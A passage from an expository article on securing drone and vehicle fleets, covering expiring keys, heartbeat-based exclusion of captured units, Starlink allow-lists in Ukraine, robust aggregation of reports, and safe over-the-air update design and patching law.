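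Suppose the period is ten minutes and someone captures a unit at 12:05. If the attack takes at least 20 minutes, the captor reads the memory at 12:25 or later and finds, at best, the key that expired at 12:20. The unit can't obtain a newer one, so the group has shut it out without anyone having to decide that it was captured. This works only if the period is no more than half as long as the quickest attack.

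The same rule excludes a healthy unit that misses one period. Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer's team simulated units moving at random around a one-kilometre square, with a radio range of 50 metres and a new key every two and a half minutes. The first wrongful exclusion came after 2.4 days on average with 60 units, and after 65 days with about 90, because units met more often. Usually, a single unit had wandered away from the others.

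### False alarms and jamming

Most operators would wait for several missed heartbeats. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 units, each sends a heartbeat to the server every ten minutes (144 a day), and the radio loses 20% of them at random. A false alarm after *k* misses needs one heartbeat that arrives, with probability 0.8, followed by *k* that don't:

1,000 × 144 × 0.8 × 0.2ᵏ

| Missed heartbeats before cut-off | Silence allowed | False cut-offs a day |
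|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 minutes | 922 |
| 4 | 40 minutes | 184 |
| 6 | 60 minutes | 7 |
| 8 | 80 minutes | 0.3 |

(Leaving out the 0.8 gives 230 a day for four misses, but that counts a run of five misses as two alarms.)

Eighty minutes is a long time to give a captor who has practised. With heartbeats every five minutes, eight misses take 40 minutes and would cause only 0.6 false cut-offs a day if each loss were independent of the last. Losses are less likely to be independent when heartbeats are closer together, because a hill that blocks one will probably block the next.

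Under jamming, missed heartbeats are no longer independent. A given unit misses eight heartbeats in a row by chance about once in 390,000 tries, but if someone jams an area containing 50 units for 80 minutes, all 50 miss eight in a row. With five-minute heartbeats, the jammer needs only 40 minutes, so the shorter interval, an apparent improvement, makes this attack easier.

Ibrahim and colleagues exclude jamming because they assume that an attacker wants to stay hidden. Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer correctly point out that jamming can't make a captured unit look healthy. But it can make the fleet disable its own healthy units, which may be all the enemy wants in a war.

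The pattern of silence helps the operator judge its cause. One unit going silent while its neighbours still answer is more worrying than 50 going silent together, because a group loss suggests a jammer or a broken relay. But a captor could also jam an area to hide the theft of one drone. If only the link to the operator is down, the units can keep monitoring each other. In SCAP, any group that stops receiving keys elects a new leader so that monitoring can continue. In the simulations, the group took less than 130 seconds to recover from losing its leader.

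Even without jamming, most cut-offs would probably be mistakes, as with tamper alarms, since 0.3 a day comes to about 108 a year. The first response should therefore be easy to reverse. After four missed heartbeats, the server could stop sending the unit new maps and keys, and neighbouring units could ignore its commands. Both restrictions would lift automatically when the unit answers. Permanently cancelling its identity can wait for a longer silence or other evidence, such as a position report from somewhere it shouldn't be. Automatic resumption carries a risk, because a well-prepared captor might need less than 40 minutes.

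### Remote erasure and credentials that expire

Engineers have worked for years on revocation in car-to-car radio networks. Cars in these networks broadcast their position and speed in signed messages, and they keep changing the short-lived certificates they sign with, called *pseudonyms*, so that nobody can track them. *Secure Vehicular Communication Systems* (2009) describes a "kill" command that disables the security module in a misbehaving car. The authority that issues certificates signs the command, and the nearest roadside radio transmits it to the car.

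Remote erasure can destroy a captured unit's data as well as its access, but the captor can block the erase command by putting the unit in a metal box. *Efficient, Scalable, and Resilient Vehicle-Centric Certificate Revocation List Distribution in VANETs* (2018) concludes that such a command is not enough on its own and that other cars also need a list of revoked certificates.

*Formal Analysis of V2X Revocation Protocols* (2017) suggests carrying revocation commands inside regular heartbeats from the authority. A captor then can't block a command without also blocking the heartbeats, and the security module can be built to stop signing when they stop arriving. The protocol also has the car confirm that it has erased its pseudonyms. This confirmation is reassuring if the car has a software fault, but worthless if a captor has already copied its keys.

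Credentials that expire need no message, because the operator can refuse to renew them. But the lost unit can use the ones it has until they run out, as *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) explains. A car may stay trusted for up to seven days after the authority has revoked it if it holds a week's supply, or up to three years if it holds three years' supply. *The Key to Intelligent Transportation* (2016) cites a European industry recommendation to load about 1,500 pseudonyms for a year, roughly four a day.

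Designers can avoid this trade-off by loading years of credentials in encrypted form and releasing each period's decryption key separately. The unit then only has to receive a short message, and the operator can use broadcast encryption to exclude lost units. Expiry also keeps revocation lists short, because expired credentials can come off the list.

Revocation lists also create work for healthy units. In *P3CDA* (2026), a scheme for drones that move between operators' areas, removing one drone changes a published number, and every other drone in the area must then update its token. A friendly drone that was out of contact at that moment would presumably look revoked when it returned.

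A credential's lifetime is hardest to choose for vehicles that work alone. According to Military Times' *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz* (2026), the Dive-LD can operate for up to ten days without returning to base. A 12-day credential loaded at launch would cover the mission with some margin, but if someone captured the vehicle on the first day, the credential would remain valid for another 11. If the vehicle instead surfaced every 12 hours to collect a new 24-hour credential, a captor would have a valid one for a day at most, but the vehicle would lose its credential if bad weather made it miss two contacts in a row.

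A vehicle whose credential has expired should therefore lose only its access to the network. It should still be able to navigate, surface and send a signed request for recovery, which the operator treats as unconfirmed.

The server and the other units check the expiry date on a unit's network access against their own clocks, so a captor can't extend that access by winding back the captured unit's clock. The captor would have to deceive the other units, for example by faking the satellite signals they take the time from. Ordinary drift is harmless by comparison, since a clock that is wrong by 20 parts per million loses less than a minute in a month. However, limits that the unit enforces on itself, such as a timer that erases its keys, depend on its own clock, which the captor holds.

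### Starlink terminals in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has tested large-scale cut-offs. Russian forces had obtained terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and mounted some on attack drones. In February 2026 Ukraine and SpaceX introduced an *allow-list*, which blocks every terminal in the country that isn't on it. An allow-list works better here than a list of known enemy terminals, because Ukraine could not know which terminals Russia had.

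Kent, Vlasova and colleagues (2026), in *Ukrainian Defense Ministry says Starlink terminals used by Russia in Ukraine*, quote a Ukrainian military source who said that all Russian terminals along the front had gone offline. Some Ukrainian terminals had also gone offline. The officer Tetiana Chornovol wrote that two of her combat positions lost communication until her unit brought in another system. Kent and colleagues could not establish how widespread the Ukrainian outages were.

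The whitelist of Starlink terminals is updated once a day, according to *Starlink terminals on the whitelist remain operational* from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. If removals follow the same schedule, a registered terminal that Russia captures could keep working for up to a day after its unit reports the loss, and indefinitely if nobody reports it.

The operator of a fleet may also not control when its units are cut off. On the night of 14 October 2026, SpaceX restricted the special accounts that exempt Ukrainian military terminals from a speed limit. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) attributes this to a White House request, though Kirill Lyukov, who runs a Ukrainian charity's drone department, did not rule out a software fault. Connections dropped at speeds between 72 and 161 kilometres an hour, and service was still not fully back two days later. Meduza's *Ukrainian military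 says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026) reports that this slowed the drones that relied on the link. An hour of missed heartbeats that night would not have shown whether a drone had been captured.

### Readmitting a unit

Any system that cuts off friendly units needs a way to let them back in, and an enemy will try to use it. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Starts Blocking Unregistered Starlink Terminals* explains that soldiers could restore a blocked terminal by submitting its identification number through DELTA, a Ukrainian military system. That number identifies the terminal but not who has it, and Russian troops looked for someone to register theirs. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian troops in Ukraine tricked into revealing battlefield locations* (2026) reports that a Ukrainian cyber unit exploited this with a fake registration service, which collected $5,870 in payments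 and data on 2,420 Russian terminals, including their locations. Ukraine's prisoner-of-war office alleged that Russian personnel had also blackmailed prisoners' families into registering terminals.

For a drone or vehicle, the check should depend on where it has been. Attestation may be enough if the unit was silent for an hour while its neighbours could see it. It isn't enough if unknown people held the unit overnight, because they may have copied its key or added an implant to its circuit board. A technician should then inspect the board, reinstall the software from a trusted copy and replace the chip that holds the keys. The unit rejoins under a new identity, and the old one stays permanently revoked so that copies of the old keys remain useless. SCAP allows this because the operator can enrol a unit at any time by giving it the current group key.

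False alarms take up technicians' time because each one requires an inspection. If an inspection takes half an hour, 184 false alarms a day would require 92 hours of work, or about 12 full-time technicians. At 0.3 false alarms a day, inspections would take an average of about nine minutes a day.

### False reports from a captured unit

A captor may try to avoid detection by returning the unit to service with its credentials intact. *Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026) warns that such a drone may behave well at first and falsify its sensor data later. The paper recommends continuously assessing each drone's behaviour, using observations from several other drones. *ESAU* (2026) describes an earlier scheme in which neighbouring devices check one another and calculate a trust value for each device.

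Trust scores catch careless captors more easily than patient ones. If the score is the share of a drone's last 100 reports that others confirmed, a drone that sends 99 true reports and one false one scores 99%, even if the false report is the only one that matters.

It is safer to limit the effect any single unit can have. If four vehicles report a channel's depth as 40, 41, 41 and 42 metres and a captured fifth reports 400, the average is 112.8 metres but the median is 41. One false value can't push the median outside the range of the honest ones. To withstand two captured units, the operator can require three matching reports, which guarantees that at least one is honest, and use five observers, which guarantees that three honest reports are available.

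The server must count distinct unit identities rather than messages, because a captor can run a hundred copies of one unit's software with the same key. Agreement among units is also weaker evidence if they all run the same model, since one painted pattern may fool all of them.

Some messages need more than one unit's word whatever its record:

| What one unit reports or sends | Harm if it is false | What to require |
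|---|---|---|
| That another unit has been captured | The fleet cuts off a healthy unit | Confirmation from other neighbours or the server |
| That a lane is clear of mines | A ship enters a minefield | A second survey by a different unit |
| That all the units behind it are healthy | Captured or infected units stay in the fleet | Each unit's own signed reply |
| New software, keys or a change of mission | The captor takes over its neighbours | The operator's signature |

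A captured unit could falsely accuse healthy units to have them removed. In SADAN, one of the protocols in the 2024 survey, a unit that suspects another asks a jury of units to attest it. If the jury finds the accused unit healthy, the accuser must undergo attestation in the next round. A false accusation therefore risks exposing a unit with altered software, but a captor with the extracted key would pass the attestation.

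Often only one vehicle can see something. The operator can then act on its report if a mistake would do little harm. One vehicle's report of a mine is therefore enough to close a lane, though its report that the lane is clear is not enough to open it, because a false report of a mine leads only to a detour and a second look.

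## Keeping units patchable in the field

Cutting off a captured unit does not fix the flaws its captor has found, which the rest of the fleet shares. To fix them, the operator has to update every unit, and anyone else who gains that ability can corrupt the whole fleet. A unit whose software cannot be changed is safe from malicious updates signed with a stolen key, but its flaws can never be fixed. Most designs therefore lock some parts of the software and allow updates to others.

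### Start-up code, keys and debug ports

Locking makes most sense for the code and keys used to start the chip. If an update could replace them, a single malicious update could install a boot program that blocked every later repair. But a flaw in permanent code, like the one in the Xbox One, lasts as long as the chip. A chip maker can reduce this risk by keeping the permanent program very small and moving everything else into a bootloader that updates can replace.

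Installing spare keys at the factory is a compromise between one permanent key and keys that can be replaced without limit. The factory can burn the fingerprints of four verification keys into the chip and leave one unburned fuse per key, which disables that key when burned. If a thief steals the first signing key, the developer signs an update with the second, and installing that update burns the first key's fuse. The developer can recover from three thefts this way, but nobody can ever add a fifth key. The chip must let each key disable only the keys before it, or the thief could use the first key to disable the other three.

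A debug port is as useful to a captor as to a repair shop, but if the maker closes it permanently, nobody can properly diagnose a faulty vehicle or rescue one after a failed update. It is better to lock the port separately on each unit. To open it, a technician sends the maker the unit's serial number and a random number the chip has just produced, and the maker signs both. The signature won't work on another unit, or on the same unit a second time. The chip checks the signature and erases its secrets, including its keys, before opening the port, so a captor who tricks the maker's service desk into signing a request still won't get the keys.

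A vehicle's replacement computer has a different key from the old one, so the update server may treat the repair as an attack. Uptane's deployment guide suggests that authorised mechanics report each replacement to the manufacturer. Letting the vehicle report the new part would be quicker, but an attack could then pass as a repair.

### Getting the update onto the unit

Installing updates automatically repairs a fleet fastest but spreads a bad update just as fast, and asking owners first slows both. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, had to urge owners of some Volvo hybrids and electric cars to install an available over-the-air repair for a fault that could leave the cars without brakes going downhill. Volvo told owners not to drive until they had installed it.

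An owner's approval also adds little security, because few owners can tell a malicious update from a genuine one when both have valid signatures. Owners do know when the vehicle is free, so a sensible rule would let them postpone an urgent update for a day or two but not refuse it. The rule would also prohibit installation while the vehicle is moving. An operator with its own engineers, however, can test an update before approving it.

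Sending updates wirelessly avoids a visit to each vehicle, but some links are too slow for large updates. At 1,000 bits a second, a gigabyte of new weights would take 93 days to reach an underwater vehicle. A *delta update*, which contains only the differences from the installed version, might be a megabyte and take a little over two hours. Delta updates work well for code, but retraining a model usually changes most of its weights slightly, so a delta saves much less unless the developer retrains only a few layers. A vehicle with a large model may therefore have to get new weights in port.

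Uptane's director can produce delta updates on demand, in which case it signs them with online keys. The vehicle should therefore rebuild the complete file and compare its fingerprint with the one signed offline. Alternatively, the developer can prepare the likely deltas in advance and sign those offline too.

Updating vehicles by cable takes longer than updating them by radio, but the connection can't be jammed, and a technician can inspect each vehicle at the same time. At half an hour each, 500 vehicles would take one technician 250 hours.

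### Two slots and a way back

A vehicle that fails to restart after an update may be lost, so many designs keep two copies of the software in separate *slots*. An update from version 11 to version 12 then goes like this:

1. The vehicle keeps running version 11 from slot A while it writes version 12 to slot B and checks the signature.
2. It restarts from slot B on trial, and a hardware timer begins to count down.
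3. Version 12 tests the sensors, the steering and the model, using recorded inputs with known answers.
4. If the tests pass, the vehicle adopts slot B. If they fail or the timer runs out, it restarts from slot A.

The designer has to decide whether the test includes contacting the operator. If it doesn't, the vehicle could adopt a version with a broken radio and never receive another update. If it does, someone who jams the radio during the trial can force the vehicle back to version 11 and whatever flaw version 12 was meant to fix. One solution is to have the vehicle fall back instead to a third, very small program that can only steer it to safety, use the radio and install updates.

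Rollback protection can prevent the vehicle from using the second slot as a fallback. Once the hardware counter rises to exclude version 11, the vehicle will refuse to start the copy in slot A. If version 12 has a fault that appears only after three days at sea, the vehicle cannot return to version 11. The developer could wait two weeks before raising the counter, but a captor could reinstall version 11 during that time. Waiting is probably right for an ordinary update. If the update fixes a serious flaw, the vehicle should copy version 12 into both slots and raise the counter soon after the trial. The second copy protects against damaged storage but not against a bug in version 12. The developer would have to fix such a bug with version 13, which could be version 11's code with only the security fix added.

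A failed installation can leave a vehicle's computers running different software versions. If a car has 20 computers and each installs an update successfully 99% of the time, all of them succeed only about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰), so nearly one car in five would end up with a mixture of versions. To prevent this, each computer can write the new version to its spare slot and report that it is ready, and a central computer can tell them all to switch once every one has reported. Uptane leaves this step to the manufacturer. Its guide warns that the method works only if the central computer neither fails permanently nor falls under an attacker's control.

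### Genuine updates that did harm

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to computers running its software. Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* reports that the file was available for 78 minutes and affected 8.5 million Windows devices. The file came from CrowdStrike through its normal update channel, so a check on its origin would have passed it.

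The file contained settings for detecting attacks and no new code. According to SecurityWeek, CrowdStrike relied on an automatic checker that had a bug, and nobody tested the file further before its release. The settings used 21 input values, but the program on each computer supplied only 20, so it read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. Many computers then crashed at every start, before they could download a correction, so people had to repair them in person. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the release. Weights and mission settings need the same tests and the same two slots as code.

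NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025) concerns an over-the-air update to 24,238 Jeep Wrangler plug-in hybrids. The update could disrupt communication between two of the car's computers, one of which might then reset and cut the drive power without warning, even on the road. The manufacturer received the first reports on 10 October 2025 and opened an investigation on 14 October, by which time NHTSA had received more than 200 complaints. The manufacturer knew of no crashes. It stopped the power losses by changing a setting on its servers while it worked on a permanent repair.

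On 10 April 2026, Tesla engineers learned that version 2026.8.6 could leave the rear camera's picture blank for up to 11 seconds after the car woke up. Tesla stopped the release that day and sent out a corrected version the next day. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V283* (2026), the fault affected 218,868 cars, and more than 99.92% had the correction when Tesla filed the report in May, leaving at most 175 without it. Tesla could repair the cars this quickly because they could still receive updates.

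### How large the first stage should be

CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) describes how the company added more stages to its releases after the July 2024 outage. In a *staged release*, a few units get the update first, and the rest get it only after those have run it for a while. Whether the first stage reveals a fault depends on how many units it includes and how common the fault is.

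| Units in the first stage | Chance of seeing a fault that affects every unit | 1 unit in 10 | 1 unit in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 41% | 5% |
| 50 | 100% | 99.5% | 39% |
| 300 | 100% | Nearly 100% | 95% |

Even a first stage of five computers would have revealed CrowdStrike's fault. The Jeep fault was harder to see. The maker estimated that every updated car had the defect, but had found only 235 customer and service records that might relate to it, about one for every 100 cars. A first stage of 242 cars might have produced two or three such records, which a busy service department could easily overlook. Vehicles should therefore report their own resets and failed tests automatically.

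The first stage also has to include every kind of hardware in the fleet. The Tesla fault affected only cars with the older Hardware 3 computer, so a trial on new cars would have missed it.

A thief who has enough keys to sign malicious software can skip the rollout stages if only the server enforces them. Each unit could instead enforce its own delay of zero to 72 hours, depending on its serial number. A malicious update would then reach about a third of the fleet on the first day, and the operator might have time to stop it. Urgent repairs would need a way to bypass the delay, such as an extra signature from several people with offline keys.

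### Ten days out of contact

Update metadata can expire after a day if the vehicle can fetch a fresh copy from the server each time it connects, even if it surfaces only occasionally. A day is too short if the vehicle has to check an update without reaching the server, for instance when a support ship brings the update out.

Suppose a survey vehicle can stay out for ten days, like the Dive-LD, and its support ship carries the update files. The metadata must stay valid for at least ten days, or 12 with a two-day allowance for bad weather. The ship leaves on 1 June with files signed that morning, and the next day the developer releases a fix for a serious flaw. An attacker who controls the ship's satellite link can block the fix and replay the old metadata, and the vehicle will accept the old files as current until 13 June. One-day metadata would have expired by 2 June, but the vehicle would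 then have rejected the genuine files on the ship too.

If this vehicle would have been out of reach until 11 June anyway, the longer lifetime gives an attacker only two extra days. The attacker could gain up to 12 days against a delivery robot that connects every day. Uptane's director signs separate metadata for each vehicle, so the operator can set a 12-day lifetime for the vehicle about to sail and a one-day lifetime for the robot. The image repository's metadata is the same for every vehicle, so it needs the longer lifetime. This doesn't harm the robot, which will still detect when the director's metadata expires.

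A vehicle with a direct link to the server can defeat replays by sending a random challenge, as in attestation, and requiring the signed reply to include it. An attacker can still block the link. When its metadata expires, the vehicle should continue its mission more cautiously, for example by switching off radio services it doesn't need and returning early.

### How fast attackers can use a patch

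Attackers can find the flaw a patch fixes by comparing the old software with the new. This used to take skilled people a long time. Anthropic cites a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit, and in June 2026 it published a study of how much AI had shortened the work.

The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits* reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview built eight working exploits in about 12 hours from 18 patches to part of the Firefox browser. The first was ready less than an hour after its patch appeared in Firefox's public source code, 18 days before Mozilla released the repaired browser. The researchers also gave the model 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. It located and triggered 18 of the flaws in under six hours, for about $2,200, and built eight complete exploits. Keeping a drone's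 source code private would therefore not delay an attacker much. Encrypting the updates helps more, because an attacker then has to extract the new version from a unit before comparing it with the old one.

Criminals have similar tools. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that Google found an AI framework designed to turn patches into exploits. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an investment firm's newsletter, describes an August 2026 attack on print servers that used flaws that had been public for four days. One person directed a few hundred AI agents, which broke into the first victim less than four hours after starting from nothing. The security company GreyNoise eventually counted 395 compromised organisations.

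Estimates of the average time before attackers exploit a flaw vary widely. The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* cites industry reports that put it at 63 days in 2018 and about seven in 2025, while the median time organisations took to finish patching rose from 32 days to 43. Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* (2026) puts it at under 20 hours but links to a critique of the data behind that figure. These figures are all for ordinary computers. Anthropic notes that attackers must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, which is harder with a drone on a private network than with a web server.

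Requiring several people to sign offline adds to the delay. The table shows the estimated time for a repair to reach a vehicle on a ten-day mission. Uptane's guide suggests that the image repository's signers might meet once a month. On that schedule, a repair would wait an average of about 15 days for signatures. The times for building, testing and staged release are illustrative.

| Step | Routine update | Urgent update |
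|---|---|---|
| Build and test | 7 days | 1 day |
| Collect offline signatures | 15 days | 1 day |
| Release in stages | 7 days | 1 day |
| Wait for the vehicle to return, on average | 5 days | 5 days |
| Total | 34 days | 8 days |

Monthly signing is too slow for an urgent repair. With signers on call, signing takes only one of the eight days a repair needs. Replacing them with an online key would save that day but would expose the whole fleet to anyone who breaks into the server holding the key. Calling vehicles home early would save more time.

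Some of this delay is harmless if attackers don't yet know about the flaw. A patch to the developer's own code can stay secret until release, but most robots run Linux and other open-source software, whose patches are public before the robot's maker has begun testing. Secrecy is also less reliable than it was. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a researcher who reported a flaw in an online shop and learned that ten other people had already reported it within six weeks. In another case, Linux distributors agreed to keep a flaw secret for five days, but outsiders found the same kind of flaw and published it within hours. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw from a rough idea of what it concerned. An operator should therefore avoid announcing that "an urgent navigation fix" will arrive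 next week.

Even eight days is far longer than 12 hours, so the operator needs protection before the repair arrives. It can send a short signed instruction that turns off the vulnerable feature, or block the relevant traffic on its own network. The Jeep's maker used a server setting similarly. These measures reduce what the vehicle can do for a few days, but they are easier to test and reverse than a new software version.

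### The outages of November 2026

Patching in a hurry is risky too. In October 2026 researchers using AI found two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. Moses, Amazon's security chief, reported that the company's decoy servers recorded an attempt to exploit them on 17 October, four days before they became public. On 21 October the FBI, the NSA and the American cybersecurity agency CISA told organisations to patch immediately or disconnect the affected systems.

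On 17 November the NSA's internal network, which carries classified information, went down. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* quotes Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as saying the PHP patching had "caused some of these systems to not come back up". The NSA mentioned only routine maintenance. It staggered its staff's arrival times, partly over fears that the restored network could not handle everyone logging in at once.

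Only weak evidence links the NSA's outage to the outages that grounded flights nationwide and disrupted Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase within days of it, though many people suspected a common cause. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) notes that only the NSA's outage was publicly and explicitly linked to AI. Microsoft blamed a network upgrade, JPMorgan blamed a software bug, and the flight disruption began with maintenance that flooded old routers with traffic. The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* reports that Clayton told Congress the incidents were separate. It also cites two unnamed people who claimed that most of them involved rapid patching.

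The NSA could send staff to a server that failed to restart, but nobody can do that for a vehicle at sea. An urgent repair therefore needs the trial start and the second slot even more than a routine one does.

### Legal duties to patch

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most products that contain software and connect to a device or network. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw in their product. From 11 December 2027, they must also supply free security updates for a support period of at least five years, unless people will normally use the product for less time. Where appropriate, products must install these updates automatically by default, but users must be able to postpone them or opt out. The duty to supply updates generally doesn't cover products that reached the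 market before 11 December 2027, although the duty to report does.

The act exempts products developed or modified exclusively for defence or national security, so an ordinary commercial drone remains covered even if an army buys it. It also exempts cars, which have their own rules, and aircraft certified under EU aviation law. Most small consumer drones aren't certified, so the act applies to them.

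For cars, the main rule is UN Regulation 156, which the EU has applied to new models since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024. It requires makers to protect updates from tampering, record which software each approved model runs, and tell the user about each update. After a failed or interrupted update, the car must be able to return to the earlier version or enter a safe state, which in practice encourages designs with two software slots. Regulation 156 governs how makers update cars but does not oblige them to release patches. A companion, Regulation 155, requires makers to monitor for new threats and respond to them.

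The United States has no general law like the Cyber Resilience Act, but carmakers must repair safety defects. An over-the-air repair still counts as a recall, so Tesla had to file a report on a fault it had already fixed in nearly every car.

### American restrictions on foreign drones

An American security rule nearly made it illegal to patch foreign drones. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must approve most electronic devices before anyone can sell them in the United States. On 22 December 2025, it added foreign-made drones and their critical components to its "Covered List" of equipment that it won't approve because of security risks. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) explains that companies can still import and sell models approved before then.

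A separate change to the FCC's rules took effect the same month and stopped makers from modifying listed equipment, even with a security patch. In January the FCC waived this restriction for a year. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (2026) extended the waiver in May until at least 1 January 2029. The waiver covers updates that reduce harm to American consumers, including fixes for vulnerabilities and changes that keep a drone working with new operating systems. When the FCC listed foreign-made advanced robots on 28 July, its *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) allowed the same kinds of updates to robots that already had approval, presumably including Unitree's.

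Foreign drones that Americans already own can therefore still get patches. DJI is using firmware updates to address the ten low-risk problems OnDefend found, according to Digital Camera World. But the waiver permits updates without requiring makers to supply them. A drone bought in 2026 could easily outlast the waiver, though the FCC's engineering office plans to recommend making the permission permanent.

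The incentive to keep patching may weaken sooner. In July the FCC proposed ending the import and marketing of previously approved drones from nine companies. sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026) stresses that owners could keep flying the drones they have. A maker that can no longer sell drones in the United States would have less reason to pay for updates for American customers.

### Who should hold the update key

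Security officials reasonably worry about foreign makers, since a company that can patch every drone in a country could also disable them all, or its government could force it to. The FCC's waiver lets these companies keep that power. Blocking updates would have stopped one possible attacker but left known flaws open to all the others, so the waiver is probably the safer choice for drones already in use. Replacing the drones is safer still when they guard a military base.

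The argument for the maker holding the key is that it knows the software and can test it, but makers can go out of business. Jacobs's *The hidden risk of driving a car* describes an owner in Southampton whose £60,000 Fisker electric car would not start because of its software. Fisker filed for bankruptcy in 2024, its servers went offline, and nearly a year later the car still hadn't moved. Vehicles that use Uptane would face a similar problem if their maker failed. Their root metadata expires after about a year and nobody can renew it without the maker's offline keys, so the vehicles would keep running but accept no further updates.

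Owners who control the key can keep a product working after its maker is gone, or repair it against the maker's wishes. They can also remove its safety limits, as Russian forces did with the "1001" firmware for DJI drones. An owner with little security experience may also be the easiest person to steal the key from.

Uptane gives fleet operators two ways to share control of updates with the maker. In one, the maker signs the software and the operator runs the director, which decides which genuine versions the vehicles install. Someone who breaks into the director can then install mismatched versions. In the other, the maker and the operator each run a director, and the vehicle requires both to agree. An attacker would then have to break into both directors, but either side can block a repair by refusing or failing to answer. Neither arrangement lets the operator write its own patch if the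 maker disappears.

The maker, the operator and an independent trustee could each hold one offline key, and the vehicle would accept new software signed with any two. If a thief has an independent 5% chance of getting each key, the chance of getting at least two is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. The maker couldn't change the fleet's software alone, and if it went bankrupt, the operator and the trustee could approve a patch from someone else. The trustee would also need a copy of the source code, and for a model's weights the training data as well, because the keys are useful only if someone can produce a working update.

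Governments may want a key of their own for emergencies, for instance to reroute cars around a flood. Uptane's guide discusses this but leaves the hardest questions open, including whether a car that receives such a command would pull over first or stop where it is. A government key would be valid for vehicles from many makers, so a thief could reach far more of them with it than with any one company's key. A government could instead send its request to each maker or operator, which would check it and sign the update itself. That would take longer in an emergency, but each fleet would keep its own keys.
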